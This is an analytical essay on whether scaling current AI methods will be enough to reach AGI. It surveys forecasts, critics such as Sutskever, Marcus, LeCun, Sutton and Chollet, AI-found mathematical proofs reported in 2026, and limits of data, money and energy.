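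A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* raised a more serious objection. E is the loss that one kind of network, trained one way on one body of data, would approach in the limit, and another kind might reach a lower loss. The fitted curve would look the same whether or not E is above the true unpredictability of the text. If E is 0.02 nats above it, then ε can never go below 0.02, and an ideal judge will always identify the model within about 230 tokens, however much compute is used.

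Barnett and Besiroglu are open about how uncertain the result is. Their first distribution gave a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so they had to adjust it to reflect that transformative AI hadn't arrived. They also proposed measuring the slowdown factor by having volunteers read text one word at a time until they were 90 per cent sure who had written it. Sempere, whom Epoch AI commissioned to review the work, called the approach "elegant".

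### Whether imitation is enough

The method assumes that a model that reaches the target, and so is indistinguishable from people, is as competent as they are. This is doubtful for rare skills because the method averages over tokens. The rare skill from the previous section lowers the average loss by only 0.000005. If a model lacked only that skill, ε would be that small, and an ideal judge would need about 920,000 tokens, the length of several novels, to notice the difference. One could apply the test only to text where the skill comes up often, and Barnett and Besiroglu do define it separately for each task. But the forecast would then need a scaling law for that kind of text, and nobody has one for most kinds of work.

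An informal test came from Amodei's 2023 prediction that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. When they met again in 2026, Patel told him that he had been right, but that it felt unsatisfying. Patel had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of office work, and it couldn't. An hour's conversation is a much weaker test than a 23,000-token paper that experts scrutinize, but this was the first time people could compare imitation with competence, and AI managed the imitation first.

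Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the assumption also fails in the other direction, since a program can play superb Go without playing like a person. They therefore call their result an upper bound. This matters more for the present recipe than it did in 2023, because RL rewards a model for getting the answer right, whether or not a person would have written it that way. In July 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors of AI writing and found that they sometimes missed text in which a model imitated a real author. But a model that writes recognisably like an AI may still be very good at its work. Today's systems could therefore reach AGI without passing Barnett and Besiroglu's test, in which case they might need far less compute than the table suggests.

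### Limits that fell

Many believers in scaling rely less on formulas than on the sceptics' record of wrong predictions. "You should never bet against deep learning", Aschenbrenner writes, and his best example is MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of the problems. The accompanying paper said that, if trends continued, it would be "impractical" to reach strong mathematical reasoning by making models bigger, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Professional forecasters also expected slow progress. A year later the best score was 50 per cent, and by 2024 it was over 90 per cent.

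In another case, according to *Will scaling work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out failures of common sense in ChatGPT that GPT-4 fixed about a month later. GPT-4 also seemed, at least at first glance, not to have the limits he had listed for neural networks in general.

A third forecast came from an admirer of the technology. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this improvement would achieve little.

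Sceptics reply that new methods removed some of these limits, so scale doesn't explain all of the progress. The MATH paper had said that new algorithms would probably be needed, and algorithms did improve a great deal. By Aschenbrenner's own estimate, the cost of running a model that scores 50 per cent on MATH fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years, a gain in efficiency that has little to do with size. The forecast about larger language models concerned pre-training at greater scale, but the models that now reason well have had a great deal of RL. Nobody has trained a model of 2026 size by pre-training alone and published how well it reasons, so that forecast may never be fairly tested.

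This reply weakens the record as evidence for any fixed recipe. It is less of a problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both expected methods to improve. It also does not help sceptics who, like Pinker, thought the limits came from neural networks themselves.

The record is also selective, because a limit makes news only when a model overcomes it. Amodei concedes that models still need trillions of words, far more than a person does, and calls this "a genuine puzzle", though he doubts that it matters. Sceptics have often been wrong about which abilities would prove out of reach, which is a good reason to distrust the next such prediction but a weaker reason to think that no ability is out of reach.

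### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

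In October an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

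In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means roughly that certain algebraic formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that both proofs have Lean versions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis had been the most famous open question about prime numbers.

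These results refute the forecast that bigger models would only produce text that sounds like reasoning, at least for the models built so far. A proof that passes a line-by-line check is reasoning by any useful standard, and the models could not have copied these proofs from their training data. The results also cover quite different kinds of work, since the unit distance problem required a construction, 3-SAT an algorithm, and VP ≠ VNP a proof that no efficient method exists. Two companies reached the 3-SAT and VP ≠ VNP results separately, which suggests that the ability comes from methods the leading laboratories share and not from one lucky trick. This is strong evidence that progress has continued, and it should raise anyone's estimate of how far current methods can go.

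The four theorems are weaker evidence that scaling will be enough for AGI, because mathematics is the subject best suited to RL. A computer can check a finished proof, so a developer can grade any number of attempts easily and reliably. Amodei was already nearly certain about tasks of this kind in February, before any of these results. He admitted doubt about novels, Mars missions and scientific discoveries that take years to confirm, and the theorems do little to resolve it.

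Nor can we tell from a proof how much of the ability behind it came from more compute and how much from a better recipe. The unevenness between fields is small, at least where people can measure it. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 170 on its index for mathematics, a record, and at 164 on the one for software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But computers can test work in both fields, so the comparison covers only the kind of work where Amodei had least doubt.

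## The view that scaling will continue and will not be enough

Someone can accept all of these results and still expect scaling to fall short of AGI. Sutskever made the fullest case for that position in his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, before AI had proved any of the four theorems. His argument is about how models learn, and it could be right even if every scaling curve continued unchanged.

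### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever began by asking why models that did very well on hard tests had far less effect on the economy than their scores suggested. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that RL might make models too narrowly focused. He also suspected that developers, wanting good scores on launch day, trained their models on tasks much like the tests. Such training explains the gap only if the models also generalise badly, since a model that generalised well would apply what it learned from those tasks to ordinary work.

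To explain this, Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

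The analogy is persuasive about careers, but in 2026 models trained heavily on problems with known answers settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Research mathematics calls for new ideas, so these results count against reading the analogy to mean that such training produces only a contest specialist. Practice can carry over from contests to research within a subject. People still dispute whether it carries over to quite different work, as a career requires.

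People also learn from far less data than models do. Sutskever pointed out that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. As a rough illustration, someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 15 years takes in about 160 million words. Chinchilla's training text was several thousand times as long, although the teenager has also had 15 years of seeing and touching things.

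Sutskever accepts that evolution explains why people need so little training in vision, hearing and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He therefore gives little weight to the fact that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. He recalled that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. But nobody's distant ancestors needed algebra or computer code. He concluded that if people learn those quickly and reliably too, they must have a better general method of learning, not just better inherited knowledge.

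This is the strongest step in the argument, because it answers the point about evolution with skills that evolution had no time to shape. It doesn't show that a machine must learn as people do to become as capable, or rule out compute as the explanation for the human advantage. Sutskever himself said that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think. He mentioned this as an obstacle to building a better learner, but if it is true, part of the human advantage comes from scale.

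He was vaguer about what the better method might be. He discussed value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong, but simple RL has to wait for the result of the game. Emotions may do a similar job in people. Sutskever recalled a patient whose brain damage had removed his emotions, and who then took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* questions how much the case proves, since the injury may also have damaged the man's reasoning. Sutskever doesn't think a value function is the missing ingredient. He said RL could get to the same place without one, only more slowly.

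The last step in the argument is Sutskever's judgement that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He gave no calculation to support it. Under the pre-training formula, 100 times the compute removes a little over half of the reducible loss, but the formula can't be used to predict how that would affect generalisation. The nearest precedent, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is some evidence against his view. GPT-4 used about 30 to 100 times as much compute, on the estimates that Aschenbrenner quotes, and was far more capable, though better methods account for some of the improvement.

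Sutskever said in the interview that present methods will "peter out" yet keep improving, and that the result will "not be 'it'", meaning the kind of system that he says nobody yet knows how to build. When Patel asked what stalling would look like, Sutskever said that AI companies might still earn "stupendous" revenue. Good products, growing sales and rising test scores are therefore not evidence against his view.

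### What others would change

Other people who expect scaling to fall short disagree about how much of the present method to keep. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose adding to it. They accept that larger models and datasets bring predictable gains, but argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, where people had already developed explicit abstractions such as formal proof languages. They would build comparable structures for fields like medicine and law, such as maps of how a field's facts are related, and use them to generate training exercises. Small specialist models would learn from these exercises, and another model would send each question to the right specialist.

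Their explanation fits the unevenness of AI progress. So does the simpler explanation that computers can check answers in mathematics and coding, which makes RL easy. The two are hard to separate because a formal proof language provides both the abstractions and the checking. A field with good abstractions but no easy way to check answers would help distinguish them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used for vision, wants to build AI on world models instead of large language models. World models learn the physical and causal regularities of their surroundings and predict what an action will lead to. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers large language models a dead end. World models can also be neural networks, so he is not rejecting deep learning.

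Yann LeCun repeated this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. He noted that no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

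LeCun had already granted that language models suit mathematics, so the theorems that followed in October and November don't count against him. His driving example is weaker than it looks, for the reason Sutskever gave about inherited vision. Driving is also a skill that AGI, as defined here, only partly requires. An AI that couldn't drive a van could still match people across most cognitive work, unless office work depends on the same understanding of the physical world, which LeCun needs to show.

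Richard Sutton rejects a different part of the recipe, the practice of treating learning as a phase that ends. He helped found the field of RL, and believers in scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit more compute beat methods built around human knowledge. But in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence. "All learning is continual," he says, and he finds it strange that the field needs a special term for it.

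Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from human writing. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton thinks developers are scaling the wrong method, though he does not object to large models. His estimate of a quarter is based on that judgement rather than on any measurement.

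François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize to promote tests of general intelligence, thinks AI developers are pursuing the wrong goal. He argued in 2019 that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The skills it already has are a poor guide, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill. Such a system might pass a thousand tests and be no better at learning to pass the next one. Sutskever has a similar complaint about the term AGI. He says it arose as a reaction to programs that could only play chess or checkers, and that pre-training, which improves a model at nearly everything at once, then encouraged people to imagine a finished mind that already knows every job. He instead imagines a system like an eager 15-year-old, which would still have to learn those jobs.

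In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, published in October, Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted Chollet's harsher remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said this to Patel in June 2024, so he was not responding to the models of 2026. He was complaining that language models had drawn attention and money away from other research. Sutskever made much the same complaint when he told Patel that the field now had more companies than ideas.

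### Hassabis and Schulman

It's also reasonable for a laboratory to pursue both scale and new ideas when it doesn't know which it lacks. Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI to need both, said in December 2025 that Google DeepMind split its effort about equally between them.

Finding new ideas and scaling them up also depend on each other. When Sutskever said that researchers could prove a new idea without the largest computers, Patel replied that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger sizes. Sutskever agreed, but his point was that the original transformer experiments had used at most 64 graphics chips, and that AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, had used two. Finding a good idea takes some compute, but far less than building the best system with it.

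Sutskever's company has therefore had good reason to acquire more compute. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the company would have access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it had raised $7 billion by late August, up from $3 billion at the time of the interview.

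John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT, has said that it is hard to know what is needed. In October 2026, daily.dev's *chat models were never going to get us to AGI* reported that he had been asking in public why superhuman chat models hadn't brought AGI. According to the site's paraphrase, his answer was that chat was the wrong target from the start, but he may have been less definite than the title. His uncertainty is still useful evidence because he has helped build some of the leading systems and would be well placed to know if inside knowledge settled the question.

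### Whether bulk data makes slow learning harmless

Poor sample efficiency matters for AGI only if developers can't make up for it with more data. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes AI companies' bet that they can. The companies plan to train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of RL environments, and they expect general problem-solving skill to result. On this view, scale will "steamroll" data inefficiency and the lack of continual learning, just as it overcame many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing.

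Even if a model learns far more slowly than people do, training it for any common occupation may be cheaper than training people, because the model needs to learn the job only once and developers can then copy it. Suppose a person takes 1,000 hours to learn a trade and a model takes 1,000 times as long, or a million hours. If 100,000 copies of the model then practise the trade, the training comes to 10 hours per copy, compared with 1,000 hours for each person.

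Training a model is harder to justify for work that is rare, new or local. A small firm may have a stock-keeping system that only five people understand. Nobody has a million hours of experience with it, and replacing five people wouldn't cover the cost of simulating it. Most jobs require some knowledge of this kind, such as which supplier always delivers late or how a particular client likes a contract worded. A model that learns slowly could therefore do the standard part of every job but very few jobs in full.

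The problem is extreme in robotics. *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) argues that an AI that could learn as well as a person would largely solve robotics, and that without one, developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Whether developers can generate the missing experience depends on the field. Belova and colleagues note that a proof language such as Lean can produce unlimited exercises that are correct by design, but warn that training on data written by another language model can make a model worse. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed object to synthetic data more generally, calling it "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so what an agent learns in advance is an approximation it must keep correcting.

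The hypothesis is probably true, but it also applies to people, who manage with approximations. Its importance for a given job depends on how much correction the job requires. The companies could also be proved entirely right if each environment made the next one easier to learn. A model that needed a million hours for its first trade, ten thousand for its hundredth and a hundred for its thousandth would have become an efficient learner through bulk training. Sutskever's doubt about generalisation implies that this won't happen, and anyone with access to the training records could check whether it does.

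### Whether memory can replace continual learning

A second proposed ingredient is continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains what language models lack by comparing them with the brain. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that hardly overlap, so a new memory doesn't wipe out old ones. The neocortex changes gradually, much as an artificial network does in training. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. Telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change its parameters. Many researchers regard this inability to keep learning as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest.

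Patel came to the same view from using the models himself. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools that use language models to help produce his show. He concluded that big companies were slow to adopt AI because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not because their management was stodgy.

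Amodei answers that a model can learn within its context, and there is now some direct evidence for this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested a model on unfamiliar games, and it scored far higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning than when it could keep only written notes. Better memory therefore provided much of the benefit of learning without changing the model's parameters.

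But a game is much shorter than a job. At an ordinary reading speed, a million tokens is about 50 hours of text. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so reading alone would fill that context about 20 times. The model would have to compress its experience, and its performance would depend on what it kept. Written summaries preserve facts and procedures better than judgement, as people find when they take over a job with only their predecessor's notes. Hidden reasoning states may preserve more than notes do, and contexts may get longer, so the limit could keep rising.

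The alternative is to update the parameters during use, but a network trained on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this problem is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop method, which keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. Oak Lab will have to demonstrate this on a network of the size it plans to use.

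Sutskever's company appears to be working on the same problem. Its first product is meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time, according to *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes. If the product works, it will support Sutskever's belief that something was missing. It might also show that what was missing was a smaller addition to present systems than his talk of a new age of research implies.

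### Whether anyone can name the missing ingredient

A claim that something is missing can't be tested until somebody says what it is. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about the learning principle that people use, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls the secrecy "a bit lame" and guesses that his company has no great ideas that its rivals lack. That is only speculation, and commercial secrecy is normal. But outsiders can't give much weight to a missing ingredient that he hasn't publicly identified, since any failure of a model will seem to confirm that it is missing.

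*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong for 2026. Critics and believers would also have to agree on a measure for each problem before anyone could call it solved or unsolved.

Chollet's side has come closest to doing this. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it measures efficiency by counting the moves a player needs to work out an unfamiliar game. Its staff expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure. In a September 2026 report, which Chollet reviewed before publication, they said that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer moves than the typical person on almost every level. They called the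 result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't quite changing the standard after the fact. But a system built by one of the companies Chollet criticised now has one well-defined version of the missing ingredient. Defenders of the idea can reply that counting moves leaves out everything the model practised before the game began. A student who had played similar games for 10,000 hours would also need few moves. To meet that objection, a test would have to count training experience as well, or use tasks so unlike the training data that practice couldn't help. Developers don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to do either.

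Symbolic models raise a similar difficulty. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs them, meaning explicit representations of objects and rules. ARC Prize found that Astra had written itself a compact notation for the rules and objects in each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates such models. But if the notation emerged from training and wasn't designed in, a believer in scaling could claim the same result. Outsiders can't tell whether it was designed in because, as Marcus complains, they know too little about how the system works. He says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

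Anyone who argues that scaling won't be enough because systems lack some ingredient has to defend both the claim that systems need it and the claim that scaling can't supply it. Marcus may have been right about the first and wrong about the second.

### An argument from structural requirements

In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, tries to defend both parts of this view. He accepts the scaling laws but argues that general intelligence has 23 separate requirements, and that neither scaling alone nor any single advance in design can meet them all. He looks for these requirements using AI research, anthropology, law and economics. A requirement stays on the list only if any general intelligence would need it, it can't be derived from another entry, it belongs to its own level of description, and at least two independent traditions support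 it. These criteria cut 30 candidates to 23. Bakshi examines six in depth and presents the other 17 as awaiting more evidence.

One of the six is symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. An AI researcher asks whether a model's tokens connect to anything except other tokens. An anthropologist notes that people build concepts by handling objects. A lawyer adds that an agent can't be a witness or sign a contract if its words aren't connected to the shared world, and an economist says that markets need representations of real conditions.

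To get from this list to a limit on scaling, Bakshi draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics don't reduce to physics. A payment, for example, can be a coin, a cheque or a change in a computer file, so no physical description fits all payments and nothing else. Bakshi argues by analogy that if the requirements of intelligence belong to different levels and don't reduce to one another, progress at one level isn't in itself progress at another.

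That may be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion that scaling can't meet all the requirements. Fodor's argument is about whether one science can replace another's explanations, not about what a single process can produce. Every payment is a physical event, and the same event can satisfy both an economist's description and a lawyer's. Natural selection likewise produced creatures that meet biological, social and economic requirements without working on them one discipline at a time. Bakshi could answer that culture and institutions also contributed. But language models train on an enormous written record of both, so he would need to show that the record isn't enough.

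The requirements are also uncertain. People are the only known example of general intelligence, so it is hard to distinguish what general intelligence requires from what people happen to have. Bakshi acknowledges this and relies on his necessity test to separate the two, but applying the test requires knowing which traits are necessary, and a single example can't show that. Being fit to sign a contract, for instance, looks more like a condition for legal standing than for intelligence. He also defines general intelligence as the capacity to gain competence in any field "given sufficient time and information", a definition that a slow learner with a great deal of data could meet.

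He states what would prove him wrong more carefully than many critics do. In the paper, he makes five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it, and concedes that designs already under development may meet some of the requirements. If the predictions hold, the systems tested lack certain abilities. To show that more scale could never supply those abilities, he would also need an argument about what training can and can't produce, which the appeal to Fodor doesn't provide.

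## The view that scaling has stalled, and which recipe it is about

Sutskever and Bakshi both accept that scaling keeps improving AI, but other critics have argued that the improvement is running out. Gary Marcus is the best known of them, although he now says people misremember his most famous article on the subject.

### Marcus's two claims

Marcus made his case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. His main objection was that the scaling laws concern how well a model predicts words, which he thought a poor measure of comprehension. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it fluently but had the person drink the juice and die, an ending no model that understood juice would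 have written.

He also objected that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He suggested that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence, he cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

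Evidence for the objection about comprehension is not evidence for the remark about diminishing returns, or vice versa. The objection is that scaling is not sufficient for AGI, which could be true even if loss kept falling as predicted indefinitely. The remark is a prediction that progress will stall, or at least slow, and that could happen even with a recipe that had already reached AGI.

Marcus's case is strongest where they overlap. Later in 2022, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he discussed a paper with 442 authors that had measured how scale affected many different tasks and found progress on only some of them. He called the abilities that weren't improving the "wall". If AGI needs even one of those abilities, a recipe that can't improve it is insufficient, however fast the rest improve. This version is also easy to test, because anyone can list the abilities that aren't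 improving and retest them on larger models. Reasoning was on Marcus's list, and later models were far better at it, though by then developers had changed the recipe.

Truthfulness has been harder to improve. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus described his tests of Grok 3, which according to Elon Musk had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Grok 3 invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. But on Epoch AI's constants, 15 times the compute removes less than 40 per cent of the reducible loss, so a believer in scaling would also have expected Grok 3 to make mistakes, but fewer than Grok 2. Error rates for both models on the same questions would have been better evidence than a few examples.

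In *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answered the 2022 argument by comparing the models with the brain. He pointed out that a system about 100,000 times smaller than the brain could reason a little, and that one only 1,000 times smaller did noticeably better. He found it strange to conclude from this that larger systems would never succeed, though he didn't claim to know that a brain-sized one would. This is a good answer to anyone who treats today's errors as permanent, but it doesn't address the abilities that didn't improve in the larger system.

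Marcus wanted neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based handling of explicit codes that ordinary software uses. His favourite evidence was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon every time, so players can't rely on memory. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one.

In May 2026 Marcus wrote on X that the 2022 article had not been about AI's upper limits, but had argued that scaling pure language models wouldn't lead to AGI and that developers would need symbolic tools. That was its main thesis, but he also predicted diminishing returns in it, and in a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM he took credit for having coined the phrase there. He had hedged the prediction with "perhaps".

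### The disappointing models of late 2024

The best support for the claim that scaling has stalled came in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported, in a story NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, that all three companies were seeing diminishing returns. OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short on coding questions unlike those in its training, and the company considered it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A new version of Google's Gemini was below internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older version, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

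Hu and Tong (2024) gave a similar account for Reuters in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*. Sutskever told them that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued, that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", and that his company was working on an alternative.

All three disappointments were relative to hopes or costs, and at least one of the models was better than its predecessor. Some disappointment is expected even if the scaling law holds, because returns per dollar shrink. On Epoch AI's constants, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. Going from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one costs an extra $90 million. The next tenfold increase costs an extra $900 million and removes less loss, because less is left to remove. The companies would have had to report a loss above the predicted curve to show that the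 law had failed, and neither story gives any loss figures.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar distinction that month in Interconnects' *Scaling realities*. He had heard nothing from inside the labs to suggest that the scaling laws were stopping, but he thought progress was slowing for the average user. Scaling laws relate compute to test loss, and a lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. GPT-4 already worked for ordinary conversation, coding and mathematics, and Lambert couldn't say what a better chat model would look like. The next model might simply be more reliable at things people already assumed it could do, an improvement he thought was "hard to get excited about".

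Lambert also said that the curves were starting to bend slightly, and that the companies were straightening them by spending more. More compute can't straighten a curve of loss against compute, because it only moves a model further along the curve. Presumably some of the money was going into something else, such as better data, which would change the recipe.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which let outsiders test whether scaling had stalled. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of one another. The largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and scored at least as well as the trend predicted. This is evidence against a stall, but it isn't conclusive,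 because OpenAI had nearly two years between the two models to improve its methods, and those improvements could have hidden a weaker return on scale alone.

A model can perform as well as the scaling law predicts and still not be worth buying. GPT-4.5 was a commercial failure, if Josh You of Epoch AI is right. He told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

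### Limits of data, money and energy

Econlib's *Learning the bitter lesson in 2026* distinguishes limits on what scaling can achieve from limits on people's ability to keep scaling. It compares AI to the Manhattan Project, which people doubted mainly because of its cost. Marcus's argument about comprehension concerns what scaling can achieve, while data, money and energy limit how long people can keep scaling.

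Data is the nearest limit for pre-training. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers can have models write more, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output level off or get worse. Genewein and colleagues think a better method is to have a model use a lot of compute on each answer, then train the next model on the good answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in a similar way. This turns a shortage of data into a need for more compute, provided that there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

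The report gives growth rates that can be used to estimate what would happen if spending levelled off. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these come to a tenfold annual gain in "effective compute". Better algorithms change the recipe, however, so compute for a strictly fixed recipe grows only 3.75-fold a year, or 1.5-fold if spending stops growing. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute on Epoch AI's constants, which at the slower rate would take nearly ten years instead of three.

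Spending can't grow at its present rate for long. Amodei said in 2024 that a leading training run cost about $100 million and that the cost would reach $100 billion in the coming years. If the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it would get there around 2032. Another seven and a half years of the same growth would bring it to $100 trillion, close to the world's current annual output.

Energy leads to a similar result. Hu and Tong reported that power shortages were already hindering training runs in 2024, and Lambert listed power supply, building permits and chip supply among the biggest obstacles. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* discusses training systems of 5 gigawatts in 2028 to 2030, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. If power use also grew 2.5-fold a year, the systems built seven years later would need nearly as much electricity as the world uses today.

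Progress could continue in the 2030s without ever larger budgets, because chips could still get cheaper and algorithms could still improve. Genewein and colleagues' rates give a 4.5-fold gain each year even if spending stays flat. But on a logarithmic scale, nearly three-quarters of that gain would come from better algorithms, so most of the progress would no longer be scaling in the strict sense.

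Genewein and colleagues describe scaling as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. If developers could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working far faster than a person, the result would almost certainly count as superintelligence. They think that whether scaling is sufficient may matter less than whether people can sustain it long enough, which they call "perhaps the central question" for this route, since money and resources would have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

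Their reasoning depends on already having AGI. A million copies of a system that can do every kind of cognitive work would make an extraordinary workforce, but if the system can't learn on the job, none of its copies can either. As they note, running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. Before AGI, whether scaling is enough to get there matters as much as how long it can continue.

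### From bigger models to longer reasoning

The companies responded to the disappointments of 2024 mostly by scaling other things. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September. Its developers trained an existing model further with RL to work through problems in steps, then let it use more compute on each answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is an unusually favourable case, but the remark shows why researchers were excited to have found something much cheaper to scale.

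GPT-5, OpenAI's next major release, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on scaling the later stages of training, on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

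In February 2025 Marcus called this extra reasoning the next big thing but predicted that it was "probably not enough" to rescue the industry. He noticed that everyone was demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would work well on open-ended problems. He was right about where the gains would be largest but too pessimistic about their size, as the theorems of 2026 showed.

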